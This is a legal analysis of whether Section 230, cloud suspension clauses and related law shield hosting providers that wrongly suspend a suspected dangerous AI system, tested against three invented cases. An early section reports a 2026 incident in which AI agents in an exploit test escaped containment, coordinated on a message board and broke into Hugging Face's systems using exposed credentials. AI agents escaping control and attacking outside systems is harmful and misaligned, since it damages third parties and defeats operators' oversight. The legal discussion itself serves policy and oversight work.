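# Legal immunity for cloud and hosting firms that suspend a suspected dangerous AI system

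## What a provider needs protection from

Cloud and hosting firms rent out the computers on which many AI systems run, and they can cut off a customer's system within minutes. If a firm suspends a system because it suspects danger, and the suspicion proves wrong, the customer may sue for its losses. The main US laws that might give the firm immunity from that lawsuit are Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act, which protects online services that restrict objectionable material, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which permits certain defences against computer attacks. Narrower US statutes, court-made defences and comparable laws abroad cover some of the cases that these two laws do not.

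Here, the *provider* is the firm whose machines run the AI system, the *customer* is whoever rents those machines, and the *developer* is the firm that built the AI. The customer and developer are often the same company. *Suspension* means stopping all or part of a customer's computing service in a way that the provider can reverse.

### What a provider can do to an AI system

An AI system consists of a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. The customer copies both onto rented machines in the provider's data centre and decides what the system does. The provider still controls the power, the network, the storage, and the software that divides the machines among tenants.

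A provider can do four things to a suspected system, in rising order of severity. It can block network traffic, which leaves the system running but unable to communicate with anyone outside. It can pause the machines, which stops the system and may lose any work the customer has done since the last saved copy. It can close the account, which also locks the customer out of its stored files and backups. Or it can delete the data, which this report does not count as suspension because it cannot be undone.

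The provider often has to choose among these on thin evidence. It can see where traffic goes and how much there is, and it receives complaints from outsiders, but it may not know what the model is doing. Under its current customer agreement, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), may not access a customer's content except as necessary to run the service or comply with the law. Google Cloud may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable use policy (the list of things customers may not do with the service), but some of both providers' suspicions will still be wrong.

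### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, a provider's lawyers could treat all this as hypothetical. That July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

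In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the relevant escape to the internet happened on July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems on July 11–13. The agents ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and used exposed credentials to enter other outside services. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

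The main message board opened on the evening of July 8, and by the afternoon of July 11 most of the agents then using it were attacking Hugging Face. A provider that waited for proof or for a judge would probably have acted too late. Waiting is also the natural choice for whoever is on duty. On June 27, during an earlier ExploitGym run, a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios counted several such missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

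No report has surfaced of a hosting firm suspending OpenAI's service over these events, so there is no stated legal basis to examine. OpenAI ran the agents in its own research environment and contained them itself. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke access credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Revoking those credentials was the nearest thing to a suspension, but it was closer to a victim securing its own systems than to a provider cutting off a customer.

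Hugging Face had also briefly hosted an AI agent's software under somebody else's account. On May 26, in a training run that OpenAI has not connected to the July attack, an agent used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's own hosting feature. If Hugging Face had shut that account, it would have cut off a user whose credentials had leaked and who quite possibly had legitimate work to lose.

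### Three cases and one bill

Three invented cases serve as the test for every law discussed from here on.

- Case 1, the attacking agent: a customer's AI agent is breaking into other companies' systems from the provider's machines, and those companies' staff complain. It later emerges that the companies had hired the customer to test their defences and had not told the staff.
- Case 2, the weapons adviser: a customer's model appears to be giving users detailed help towards a biological weapon. There is no computer intrusion. A user sends the provider transcripts, and specialists later conclude that the answers contained nothing dangerous.
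- Case 3, the precaution: nothing harmful has happened, but an outside laboratory gives a credible warning that the customer's model can escape its operator's control. The laboratory later finds a fault in its test and withdraws the warning.

In each case the provider pauses the customer's machines and locks the account for nine days. It deletes nothing and restores service once it learns of the mistake. The customer has not broken the law or its contract.

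The customer then claims $5,552,960, a figure that is also invented and is the same in all three cases. Of this, $552,960 is for nine days of 1,024 reserved processors at $2.50 an hour each, or $61,440 a day. The other $5 million is for lost business and a ruined training run (the long computation that produces a new model).

Its lawyers would probably plead several of these claims together, though the names and requirements differ between legal systems:

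- Breach of contract: the provider promised a computing service and withheld it without the right to.
- Interference with business: the provider wrongfully disrupted the customer's dealings with its own clients.
- Damage to property: the shutdown ruined, or locked away, the customer's model and data.
- Unfair competition: the provider sells AI of its own and used safety as a pretext to hold back a rival.

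### Immunity, authorisation, safe harbour and contract

Lawyers and journalists often use "immunity" for any rule that helps a defendant. The differences decide who pays the $5.55 million.

An *immunity* defeats a lawsuit even if the conduct would otherwise be unlawful. In Case 1, it would end the claim even if the provider had no contractual right to suspend. An *authorisation* makes conduct lawful but does not necessarily bar every lawsuit over it. The provider could argue that the law permitted the suspension, but the customer might reply that the provider had promised in its contract not to suspend, and they would then dispute whether the permission overrides the promise.

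A *safe harbour* protects only those who meet its stated conditions, so a provider that misses one loses the protection even if its decision was sensible. For example, under its Cloud terms, Google closes the accounts of repeat copyright infringers in appropriate circumstances, because it must do this to keep its safe harbour under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

A *contractual limit on liability* is an agreement in which the customer accepts in advance that the provider may suspend service, or that the provider will pay no more than a set sum if it suspends wrongly. Because this requires no legislation, providers already have this kind of protection, and it makes sense to measure it first.

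### How far the cloud contracts already go

The standard terms of three large firms all contain a suspension clause, but the clauses differ in how they treat an honest mistake.

AWS may suspend all or part of a service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The determination only has to be reasonable when AWS makes it, so a suspension can comply with the contract even if the suspicion later proves false.

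Under the April 2026 version of Google Cloud's terms, Google asks a customer who violates the acceptable use policy to correct the violation, and may suspend if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. Google may suspend at once if it reasonably believes this is needed to protect its services, its infrastructure, or other customers and their users. That ground applies even if the belief turns out to be wrong, but it does not cover harm to anyone else. Google may also suspend at once if the customer *is in breach* of a list of restrictions, which includes the acceptable use policy. This lets Google skip the 24 hours, but only if the customer has actually broken a restriction, so Google cannot rely on this ground if it was wrong about the facts.

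Under Microsoft Azure's Online Subscription Agreement, dated March 2019, Microsoft may suspend a customer that violates the acceptable use policy or other terms. This wording, too, requires an actual violation. The only security ground based on reasonable need concerns unauthorised access to customer data. Microsoft must also limit a suspension to the minimum necessary part of the service and lift it when the need ends. A provider under these terms that paused 1,024 processors when a network block would have been enough could be in breach for that reason alone.

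Applied to the three mistaken suspensions, the clauses come out roughly as follows.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, attacking agent | Covered if the judgement was reasonable | Covered only if Google reasonably saw a threat to its own services or customers | Doubtful: no actual violation |
| Case 2, weapons adviser | Probably covered, as a risk of liability to AWS or others | Doubtful: no actual violation | Doubtful: no actual violation |
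| Case 3, precaution | Arguable: turns on how good the warning was | Arguable, if an escape would threaten Google's systems | Weakest: no clear ground |

The terms keep changing. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a Google revision in September 2026 that expanded suspension for customers at risk of not paying but left the clause on security suspensions unchanged. A further revision, dated October 12, extended Google's list of restrictions to the use of "AI Agents", according to ConductAtlas. That strengthens Google's position against an agent that really is attacking someone, but it does little for Google in Case 1, where the agent had permission.

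If the suspension falls outside the clause, the provider's protection comes mostly from the limits on liability. All three firms exclude lost profits and revenue. AWS also excludes the value of the customer's content and any liability for the service being unavailable, so the customer could recover almost none of the $5.55 million. AWS may also bill the customer for charges incurred during the suspension. Under Google's and Microsoft's terms, the customer has a better chance of recovering the $552,960, which it would present as a direct loss. Those terms also leave more room to argue over whether the cost of repeating the training run is a direct or consequential loss.

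All three firms also cap their liability at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that had rented this cluster for a full year would have paid about $22.4 million, four times its claim. The cap would reduce what the provider owes only if the customer had paid for 90 days or less. For a large, established AI company, the exclusions therefore matter much more than the cap.

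AWS and Google can also end the standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so a customer whose service was suspended would struggle to claim damages for years of lost business.

These are standard terms, however. Google's terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement for the same services, and a company renting a thousand processors may well have the bargaining power to negotiate one.

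### Where the contracts stop

*Notice* is the easiest gap to close. AWS's right to suspend arises "upon notice", and Microsoft must warn first unless it reasonably believes that it has to act immediately. An email is enough, and under AWS's terms it takes effect when sent, whether or not the customer receives it. But if an automatic system cuts the connection without sending anything, AWS's suspension clause doesn't cover the suspension. The limits on damages would still apply, but AWS would lose its simplest answer to every claim, that the customer had agreed to the suspension.

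*Gross negligence* is more dangerous for the provider. For customers in the European Union that contract with its European company, AWS lifts both the exclusions and the cap on its liability if it has been grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. The customer could then claim the full $5.55 million. In a clause for small Australian businesses, AWS describes gross negligence as negligence combined with wilful and significant disregard of an obvious and material risk. A provider that acted on a credible warning in Case 3 should be safe from that charge, but one that knew a training run was under way and acted on an anonymous message nobody had read might not be.

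Outside Europe, whether the liability limits cover gross negligence depends on the governing law. The general liability clauses of AWS, Google and Microsoft do not name gross negligence as an exception, but all three limit liability only as far as the applicable law allows. AWS added references to such legal limits in September 2025 (AWS, 2026).

A cap on damages also doesn't prevent an order to restore service. Google's terms let both sides seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions, and an arbitrator hearing a dispute with AWS can grant an injunction too. If the customer in Case 3 obtained an order on the second day, the provider would have to switch the model back on while the warning still stood. This may be the most serious gap for safety, since a cap limits only the provider's financial loss, and the suspension was meant to prevent harm from the model.

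The last group of claimants has no contract with the provider. Examples are a hospital that relied on the customer's model, or a developer whose model the customer was running. Local law determines whether they can sue for a purely financial loss, but if they can, the caps and exclusions do not bind them. Providers address this risk with an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover such claims. AWS's indemnity covers third-party claims about the customer's use of the service, but a customer could object that the hospital's claim is about AWS's decision rather than anybody's use. Google's does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Google's own breach of the agreement, and a suspension without a valid ground would be such a breach.

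## Does Section 230 reach a cloud firm and an AI system?

If the contract does not protect the provider from a claim, the provider needs a law that defeats the claim. US technology firms usually turn first to Section 230, which Congress wrote with online message boards in mind.

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for libels users posted on its bulletin boards because it exercised editorial control over the boards. After that ruling, a service that removed some offensive posts ran a greater legal risk than one that removed none. Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996 to reverse this. Subsection (c)(1) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects the service against lawsuits over what it takes down.

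### What a provider has to establish

The wording is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230*, which copies a later release of the Code, shows the section still in place. To win under subsection (c)(2)(A), a provider has to establish that:

- it is a "provider or user of an interactive computer service";
- what it restricted was "material";
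- it acted "to restrict access to or availability of" that material;
- it considered the material obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", to give only part of the list;
- it acted "voluntarily" and "in good faith".

If the provider succeeds, the court may not hold it liable for the action. The protection depends on how the provider regards the material. The provider is mistaken about the facts in all three test cases, but that does not by itself forfeit the protection.

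The provider's reasons for acting largely determine whether the material was objectionable and whether the provider acted voluntarily and in good faith. The words about services, material and access raise the more basic question of whether a law about offensive posts applies to rented processors at all. Few courts have had to consider that question. *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes subsection (c)(2) as "underlitigated" compared with (c)(1). The most useful decisions concern chat rooms, antivirus software and web hosting, and several of them interpret (c)(1).

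### Is the provider an "interactive computer service"?

Section 230's definition of an "interactive computer service" covers information services, systems and "access software providers" that let "multiple users" reach a server. An access software provider is a firm whose software performs functions such as filtering, analysing, transmitting or caching content. The definition expressly includes services that provide internet access.

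The most generous reading comes from *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc*. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's antivirus software classed the program as malicious and blocked it, and Zango sued for interference with its business. Judge Rymer (2009), writing for the Ninth Circuit, held Kaspersky immune under subsection (c)(2)(B), a neighbouring provision that relies on the same definition. The Ninth Circuit is a federal appeals court whose rulings bind lower federal courts only in the western states.

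Kaspersky's customers ran software that fetched updates from the company's servers. Rymer found this enough to meet Section 230's definition of an interactive computer service, even though Kaspersky didn't run a website where people posted things. She called access by multiple users to a server the definition's "singular requirement" and declined to require that the service connect people to the internet or that users deliberately seek access.

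*Shared web hosting* passes this test easily. *Doe v. GTE Corporation* concerned secretly filmed videos of college athletes that were sold through websites GTE hosted. In that case, Judge Easterbrook (2003) described hosting as an internet address, a fast connection, and storage on a server that is always on. Anyone who visits the site is a user of that server. According to Internet Library, the trial court had already held that web hosts count as service providers under Section 230.

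Easterbrook, a Seventh Circuit judge, also wrote that a web host that filters out offensive material "is not liable to the censored customer". That sentence strongly favors cloud firms, but GTE had not filtered anything. The athletes sued because it had left the sites up, and they lost because they could not point to a state law that required a host to investigate its clients and cut off the bad ones. Stanford CIS (2003) therefore classes the court's discussion of Section 230 as dicta, meaning remarks that the court did not need for its decision and that later courts may disregard.

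*A public cloud* supplies the same three things, plus processors. Its customers' staff log in to manage their machines, and the public can access whatever those machines serve. On Rymer's reading, that should be more than enough, but the appeals courts that could have decided this for a cloud company avoided the question.

Salesforce sells cloud-based software for managing customer relationships. One of its clients was Backpage, an advertising site that facilitated sex trafficking, and victims sued Salesforce in several courts for helping the site grow. In the Chicago case, brought by a plaintiff known as G.G., the trial judge ruled in 2022 that Salesforce was an access software provider. Goldman, in *Section 230 Helps Salesforce Defeat Sex Trafficking Lawsuit*, reports that the judge also rejected the argument that Section 230 covers only firms with publicly accessible platforms. That ruling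 would have helped cloud firms, but the Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment in 2023 on other grounds and expressly left the point unresolved. It then refused to rehear the case. In *The 7th Circuit’s Section 230 Jurisprudence’s Impact on FOSTA Cases*, Goldman regrets that refusal because he thinks the 2023 ruling was "clearly wrong and garbled".

In the Texas case, the trial judge formally asked the Fifth Circuit whether Salesforce provides an interactive computer service. Judge Morales (2024), in *A.B. v. Salesforce*, did not answer because he decided the appeal solely on the ground that the victims' claims did not treat Salesforce as a publisher or speaker.

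Salesforce's defeats only partly weaken the immunity defense of a provider that suspends a customer. Both appeals courts ruled against the company because of the words "publisher or speaker", which appear in subsection (c)(1) but not in (c)(2)(A). A provider that relies on (c)(2)(A) therefore does not have to show that the customer's claim treats it as a publisher.

*A cluster rented whole to one customer* is a harder case. If the 1,024 processors in the test cases sit on a closed network that only the customer's engineers can reach, the customer would say that the cluster is a private machine with a single user. The provider has a good reply, because the wording refers to users rather than customers, and ten engineers with ten logins are multiple users. Rymer's reading also helps the provider, because automatic connections by software counted in Kaspersky's favour.

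The provider could also argue that its status depends on its business as a whole. A firm that runs a public cloud for thousands of customers plainly provides at least one interactive computer service, and the immunity belongs to the firm. Read literally, this argument would let any company with a multi-user server claim the status for everything it does. Zango raised a similar worry about software companies that offer online updates. Rymer replied that the other conditions of the immunity would exclude most of them, since a word processor or a video game does not restrict access to objectionable material. A court that took the same approach here would accept that the provider meets the definition and examine the suspension itself more closely.

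A cloud firm that does not provide an interactive computer service could still argue that it is a "user" of one because it uses the internet. Goldman argues that Salesforce should have qualified as a user even if it was not a provider. On balance, most cloud firms probably qualify. The doubtful case is a cluster with no outside connection and a single set of credentials.

### Is an AI system "material"?

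Congress did not define "material". The provider's best authority that software can qualify is the decision in a suit against America Online (AOL). John Green, a subscriber, sued AOL for failing to police its network. He said that another user in a chat room had sent him a "punter", a small program that froze his computer, and he put the damage at about $400 and five hours' work.

AOL relied on subsection (c)(1), which applies to "information". Green replied that the word means the communication of knowledge, not an unseen signal that halts a machine. In *Green v. America Online*, Judge Rosenn (2003), writing for the Third Circuit, sided with AOL, so a program that nobody reads and that does harm only by running counted as information. He agreed with the trial judge that the dictionary includes "signal" among the meanings of "information", and that Green's narrow reading would defeat the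 purpose of the law.

The decision in Kaspersky's favour goes a step further, because it concerns "material" and an action against software. Kaspersky's product stopped people from downloading Zango's program. According to Zango, it also disabled part of the program where it was already installed and interrupted it with a warning whenever it tried to reach the internet. Rymer treated all of this as restricting access to malware. If an antivirus company restricts access to material when it cuts a running program off from the network, a cloud firm has a respectable argument that it does the same when it cuts off an AI agent.

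Neither case settles whether a program is "material." Rosenn was interpreting a different word in a different subsection, and the company in that case had taken no action. In the Ninth Circuit, Zango had dropped its argument that its software was not objectionable, and the judges did not discuss whether software is material.

The opposing argument starts with the wording of (c)(2)(A), which covers material that is "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing", whether or not the Constitution protects it. These words describe things that people read, watch or hear. The policy aims that Congress wrote into the section have a similar focus, and include giving users control over the information they receive and helping parents restrict what their children see. A running process, by contrast, occupies processors, opens connections and changes files, which a customer could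 fairly call conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) summarises the section as leaving services responsible for "activities unrelated to third-party content", and the customer would say that its interrupted computation falls into that category.

"AI system" is too broad a term for this dispute. A court would do better to take separately the parts that a suspension affects.

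*Model weights*, the numbers that make up the model, are kept as a file in the provider's storage, like the images and pages on the sites that GTE hosted. People don't read weights, but they didn't read the punter program in Green either. If the customer offers the weights for download, they are about as close to ordinary hosted content as any part of an AI system gets. If the customer keeps them private, they are still a file, but it is harder to argue that they are "offensive material".

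*Outputs* are the text, images or code that the model produces for its users. Congress had text on a screen in mind, and it should not matter under (c)(2)(A) that a machine wrote it. Subsection (c)(1) applies only to information from "another information content provider", so parties could argue over who wrote a chatbot's answer, but (c)(2)(A) has no such requirement.

However, Easterbrook suggested, but did not adopt, a reading under which a service that creates the objectionable information itself would lose the protection of (c)(2). A cloud firm that built the model, or helped to train its customer's model, might have to argue against that reading.

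*A running agent* is the least like a document. It consists of a model, the software that lets the model act, and a stream of commands to other machines. The commands are the easiest part to fit into the statute, because an instruction that breaks into somebody's server is a signal, much as Green's punter was. The process that generates the commands is harder to fit. A court that followed Rymer might find it enough that the agent is software. A court that focused on the statutory list might well decide that the provider had stopped an activity rather than restricted material.

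### Does stopping a computation "restrict access"?

Even if the model counts as material, the provider must still have acted to restrict "access to or availability of" it, and some suspensions fit those words better than others.

A public chatbot is a straightforward case because when the provider pauses the machines, users can no longer get answers, which makes the material unavailable in the ordinary sense. It would be odd if the provider were protected for deleting a page of dangerous instructions but not for switching off the program that writes them on request.

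The immunity is harder to apply to a private training run, because nobody outside the customer's company can access the run and the finished model does not yet exist. The statute protects action taken "to restrict access", which suggests that restricting access has to be the aim. A provider that halts a training run usually wants to stop the computation and doesn't much care whether the customer can open its files. The provider could answer that the statute does not specify *whose* access must be restricted, and that the customer loses access to the saved copies of its half-trained model. Both points are true, but that loss is a side effect of stopping the run.

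A provider has a better argument for Section 230 immunity if the danger is that the model will escape its operator's control. The model might copy its weights to machines where the operator can no longer delete them, and a provider that cuts the network to prevent this is trying to limit where the weights are available. The argument is weaker if the provider pauses the processors, although this also stops the model from copying itself. The argument gives little help to a provider that fears the model for reasons other than copying.

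The customer could borrow a distinction from the Texas litigation. Salesforce had argued that the victims were really demanding that it police its products and withdraw them from customers who misused them. Morales replied that policing the use of a product is not typically a publisher's job, unlike monitoring, screening and deleting content. A suspended customer would say that its provider likewise withdrew a product, its processors, and screened no content. The provider would reply that Morales was deciding who is a "publisher or speaker", and that Salesforce, unlike a cloud host, neither stored nor transmitted the offending advertisements. The distinction is therefore useful rhetoric for the customer, but it doesn't bind a court interpreting (c)(2)(A).

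A related difficulty is that a provider often closes a whole account when it objects to one thing in it, and the account may hold payroll records and an unrelated website as well as the suspect model. Judges have sometimes written as if cutting off a customer entirely were covered. Easterbrook noted that GTE's contracts let it cut off any customer engaged in improper activity, then described the immunity as a safety net for hosts that filter. An earlier Ninth Circuit opinion, *Batzel v. Smith*, described (c)(2) as protecting services from claims over "the taking down of a customer's posting". But Rymer pointed out that (c)(2) was not relevant to the result in that case, and a posting is much smaller than an account.

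None of these opinions decided a claim by a customer whose host had closed their entire account. In *Green*, a subscriber claimed that AOL's action against bulk email was consumer fraud, and the Third Circuit upheld AOL's immunity under (c)(2). There, too, AOL had acted against particular unwanted material, not against the subscriber's account.

Section 230 protects a provider that restricts material "that the provider or user considers" objectionable. A customer could therefore concede that the provider is immune for suspending the suspect model and still sue over losing access to its payroll records. The provider would answer that it could not safely separate the two in the time it had. That answer will be more convincing if the model and the records shared machines than if the provider could have cut off the model by blocking one network address.

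A harsher measure can fit the statute better than a milder one. Blocking traffic restricts access to whatever the traffic carries. Closing the account is harsher, but it fits the statute's wording well because it restricts access to stored files. Pausing the processors falls between the two in severity but is the hardest to describe as restricting access to anything, particularly when only the customer could reach the machines. In the test cases, the provider both pauses the machines and locks the account. A court could grant immunity for the lock but not for the pause, and the parties would then have to argue about which one caused the $5.55 million in losses.

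### What subsection (c)(2)(B) adds for blocking tools

Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects any action taken to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to the same kinds of material. (The text actually refers to material described in "paragraph (1)", which describes none. A note in the U.S. Code suggests that Congress meant subparagraph (A), and Rymer read it that way.)

Kaspersky won immunity under this provision, which usefully omits two terms found in (c)(2)(A), the word "voluntarily" and any mention of good faith. Rymer did not decide whether courts should read a good-faith condition into it, because Zango had raised the point too late. She held that immunity did not depend on whether Kaspersky's customers could override the block, since they had chosen to install the software and Kaspersky had made the means of blocking available to them.

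Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a firm could use such broad immunity to block its competitors. The Ninth Circuit later held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that the immunity does not cover blocking software for anticompetitive reasons.

For a cloud firm, (c)(2)(B) is most useful when the firm warns others. A provider might publish a list of network addresses from which AI agents seem to be attacking, or offer a firewall that uses such a list. If the list wrongly includes a customer's address and other companies refuse that customer's traffic, the customer may sue whoever compiled the list. The compiler's position looks much like Kaspersky's if a court accepts that the blocked traffic is objectionable material.

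Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects a provider only when it gives *others* the technical means to restrict access to material, the single constraint Rymer identified. A provider that pauses a customer's machines restricts the material directly, so it has to rely on (c)(2)(A).

A cloud firm might instead give a developer, in advance, a control that suspends any copy of the developer's model running on the cloud, including copies that belong to other customers. If the developer used the control by mistake, the cloud firm could argue that it had only made the technical means available. The developer would need its own defence, probably under (c)(2)(A) as a *user* of the cloud. Kaspersky's customers, however, were blocking software on their own computers. Shutting down somebody else's machines is more drastic, and a judge might not accept that Congress meant to protect a firm for supplying such a control.

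### The three test cases

Section 230 best fits Case 2, the weapons adviser. The model's answers are text, users receive them over the internet, and the suspension makes them unavailable. If the customer runs its service on a public cloud, the provider has a strong argument on all the elements discussed here. The main risk is that the suspension is too broad. If the chatbot used only some of the 1,024 processors and the others were doing harmless work, the customer would claim for the loss of the others.

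In Case 1, the attacking agent, the provider can say that it restricted the commands and attack code that the agent was sending to other companies. *Green* supports treating commands and code as information, and *Zango* supports treating a program's removal from the network as restricting access to it. A network block would therefore have a reasonable chance of protection. To protect the nine-day pause of the processors, the provider would have to persuade a court that stopping the agent was simply the means of stopping its traffic. It would also have to address a difference from both precedents, which involved harmful software being sent to a service's own customers, whereas here the customer is the source. The statute's wording does not make that difference decisive. If the provider had also sent the agent's addresses to the companies under apparent attack, it could defend the warning under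 (c)(2)(B), but not the pause.

Case 3, the precaution, fits Section 230 worst. The provider has no complaint about anything the model has said or sent. Since the customer is claiming for a ruined training run, part of the cluster was probably doing work that no outsider could reach. The provider would have to argue that unfinished weights are "material" and that it paused the machines to stop those weights from becoming available elsewhere. If the customer had the whole cluster to itself, it might also dispute the "multiple users" requirement.

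No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights or a running agent are "material" under (c)(2)(A), whether halting a private computation restricts access to anything, or whether a cluster with one tenant counts as an interactive computer service. The provider in Case 3 might need to win on all three questions before a judge considered whether an AI system that has done nothing wrong can be "objectionable".

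## Is a dangerous AI system "objectionable", and what is good faith?

Even if a court accepts that an AI system is material and that a suspension restricts access to it, the provider must have considered the material objectionable and acted in good faith. Section 230(c)(2)(A) lists material that is "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". The first six terms seldom describe a dangerous AI system, such as a model that breaks into servers, so the provider's immunity usually depends on "otherwise objectionable". Judges and scholars disagree about how much that phrase covers.

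### Two readings of "otherwise objectionable"

On the broad reading, "objectionable" covers anything the provider sincerely objects to. The main support is the wording "material that the provider or user considers to be" objectionable, which makes the provider's own opinion the test. A provider that sincerely thought a model dangerous would qualify almost automatically.

On the narrow reading, "objectionable" covers only material similar to the six kinds listed before it. Two trial courts leaned this way. In *National Numismatic v. eBay* (2008), eBay claimed immunity in a dispute over an auction of possibly counterfeit coins. The Florida judge found it hard to accept that Congress had coins in mind, since the listed words describe pornography, graphic violence and harassment. In *Song fi v. Google* (2015), YouTube had removed a video because of an allegedly inflated view count. The California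 judge could see why inflated counts troubled YouTube, but did not think Congress meant to protect a service for removing material merely because it posed a "problem".

*Interpreting § 230(c)(2)*, a June 2021 draft by law professors Candeub and Volokh, gives the fullest defence of the narrow reading and quotes both rulings. It starts from a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When general words follow a list of specific ones, courts often limit the general words to similar things. For example, one federal statute exempts the employment contracts of sailors, railway staff and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". The final phrase could cover a hotel clerk if read alone, but the Supreme Court limited it to transport workers because sailors and railway staff both work in transport.

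Candeub and Volokh look to the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which included Section 230, to find what the section's six words have in common. Other parts of the Act dealt with obscene or harassing telephone calls, sexually explicit cable programmes and violence on television. Congress had regulated harassing calls since 1968 and obscenity on cable since 1984. On their view, the six words all describe speech that Congress already regarded as fit for regulation when sent over telecommunications networks.

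"Otherwise objectionable" should therefore cover other material the Act dealt with, such as anonymous threats, repeated unwanted communications, and attempts to entice children into sexual crimes. It should not cover political opinions, because the Act expressly kept political and religious content out of its television ratings.

Candeub and Volokh add three supporting points. If the phrase covered everything, Congress would have had no need to list six examples. Subsection (c)(1) has no such list, which suggests that Congress meant the list in (c)(2) as a limit. And in the House debate, every member who spoke about the substance of Section 230 talked about keeping unsuitable material away from families and children.

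The Ninth Circuit had rejected a version of this argument two years earlier. The court said that lewd material is not necessarily similar to violent or harassing material, and that a list of dissimilar things does little to help interpret the general words after it. It thought Congress more likely wanted the phrase to cover unwanted content that nobody could identify in the 1990s. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, also relied on the variety of the list. Candeub and Volokh reply that the court overlooked the link to the rest of the 1996 Act.

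That link is real, but it comes from legislative history rather than from a feature the materials share, so a judge who reads only Section 230 would not find it. The point about the redundant list is harder to answer, because the six examples add almost nothing on the broad reading. A court that wanted some limit could take a middle course that Nicholas Conlon proposed in 2014 and that Candeub and Volokh mention in a footnote. Under his proposal, the listed materials all make an online service worse for its users, a test that malware would easily pass.

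Candeub and Volokh were writing about state laws that would stop social networks from discriminating between viewpoints. They stress that under their reading a firm may still block what it likes unless some other law requires it to carry the material. They doubt, for instance, that any state would ban spam filters or that a court would treat filtering as a legal wrong. This is less reassuring for a cloud provider, which has usually signed a contract to supply the service it suspended and, without immunity, would have to defend against a claim that it breached that contract.

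### A rival's software: *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*

The most important appellate decision on the phrase "otherwise objectionable" is the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Both companies sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" to include any program that users did not seem to like. Its software immediately began quarantining Enigma's two most popular programs, SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma sued two days later.

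Enigma's later complaint went further, according to a 2024 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*. The complaint alleged that a tool Malwarebytes bought from another company began flagging Enigma's programs only after the purchase. It also alleged that when Enigma announced an installer that would disable Malwarebytes' product, Malwarebytes began blocking every Enigma web address as a "Malicious Website". Enigma has not had to prove any of this, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the complaint is true.

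The trial judge dismissed the case because he read the earlier decision in Kaspersky's favour as leaving the choice of what to block entirely to the security company. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Schroeder held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons. She reasoned that immunity for blocking rivals would defeat two aims Congress had written into Section 230, preserving a competitive market and giving users more control.

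Schroeder nevertheless refused to confine "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material. She wrote that spam, malware and adware are close enough to harassing material to qualify even under *ejusdem generis*. This is the most useful sentence in the opinion for a cloud provider facing an attacking agent, but it isn't a holding, because she expressly left open how the phrase relates to the rest of the list.

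Malwarebytes also argued that it had an honest reason to block the programs: they used deceptive tactics to frighten people into downloading them. The court did not decide whether that was true. Enigma had specifically alleged that the reason was a cover for hostility to a competitor, which was enough to let the case proceed.

Judge Rawlinson dissented. She wrote that the statute does not distinguish competitors from anyone else, and that the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written it too broadly, which was not for judges to fix. She also criticised the majority for holding that a provider may not block material because of who produced it. Tushnet (2020) points out in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* that the majority had removed that broader language when it amended its opinion. The removal matters for AI because a provider may reasonably treat a warning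 more seriously if the developer has lost control of a model before.

*Enigma* arose under subsection (c)(2)(B), the provision on blocking tools. TechFreedom's *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary* objects that the court added a good-faith requirement to that provision. The decision also affects a provider that relies on (c)(2)(A), because both provisions use the same list of material. In the western states, a customer that alleges an anticompetitive motive can now dispute whether the material was "objectionable" as well as whether the provider acted in good faith.

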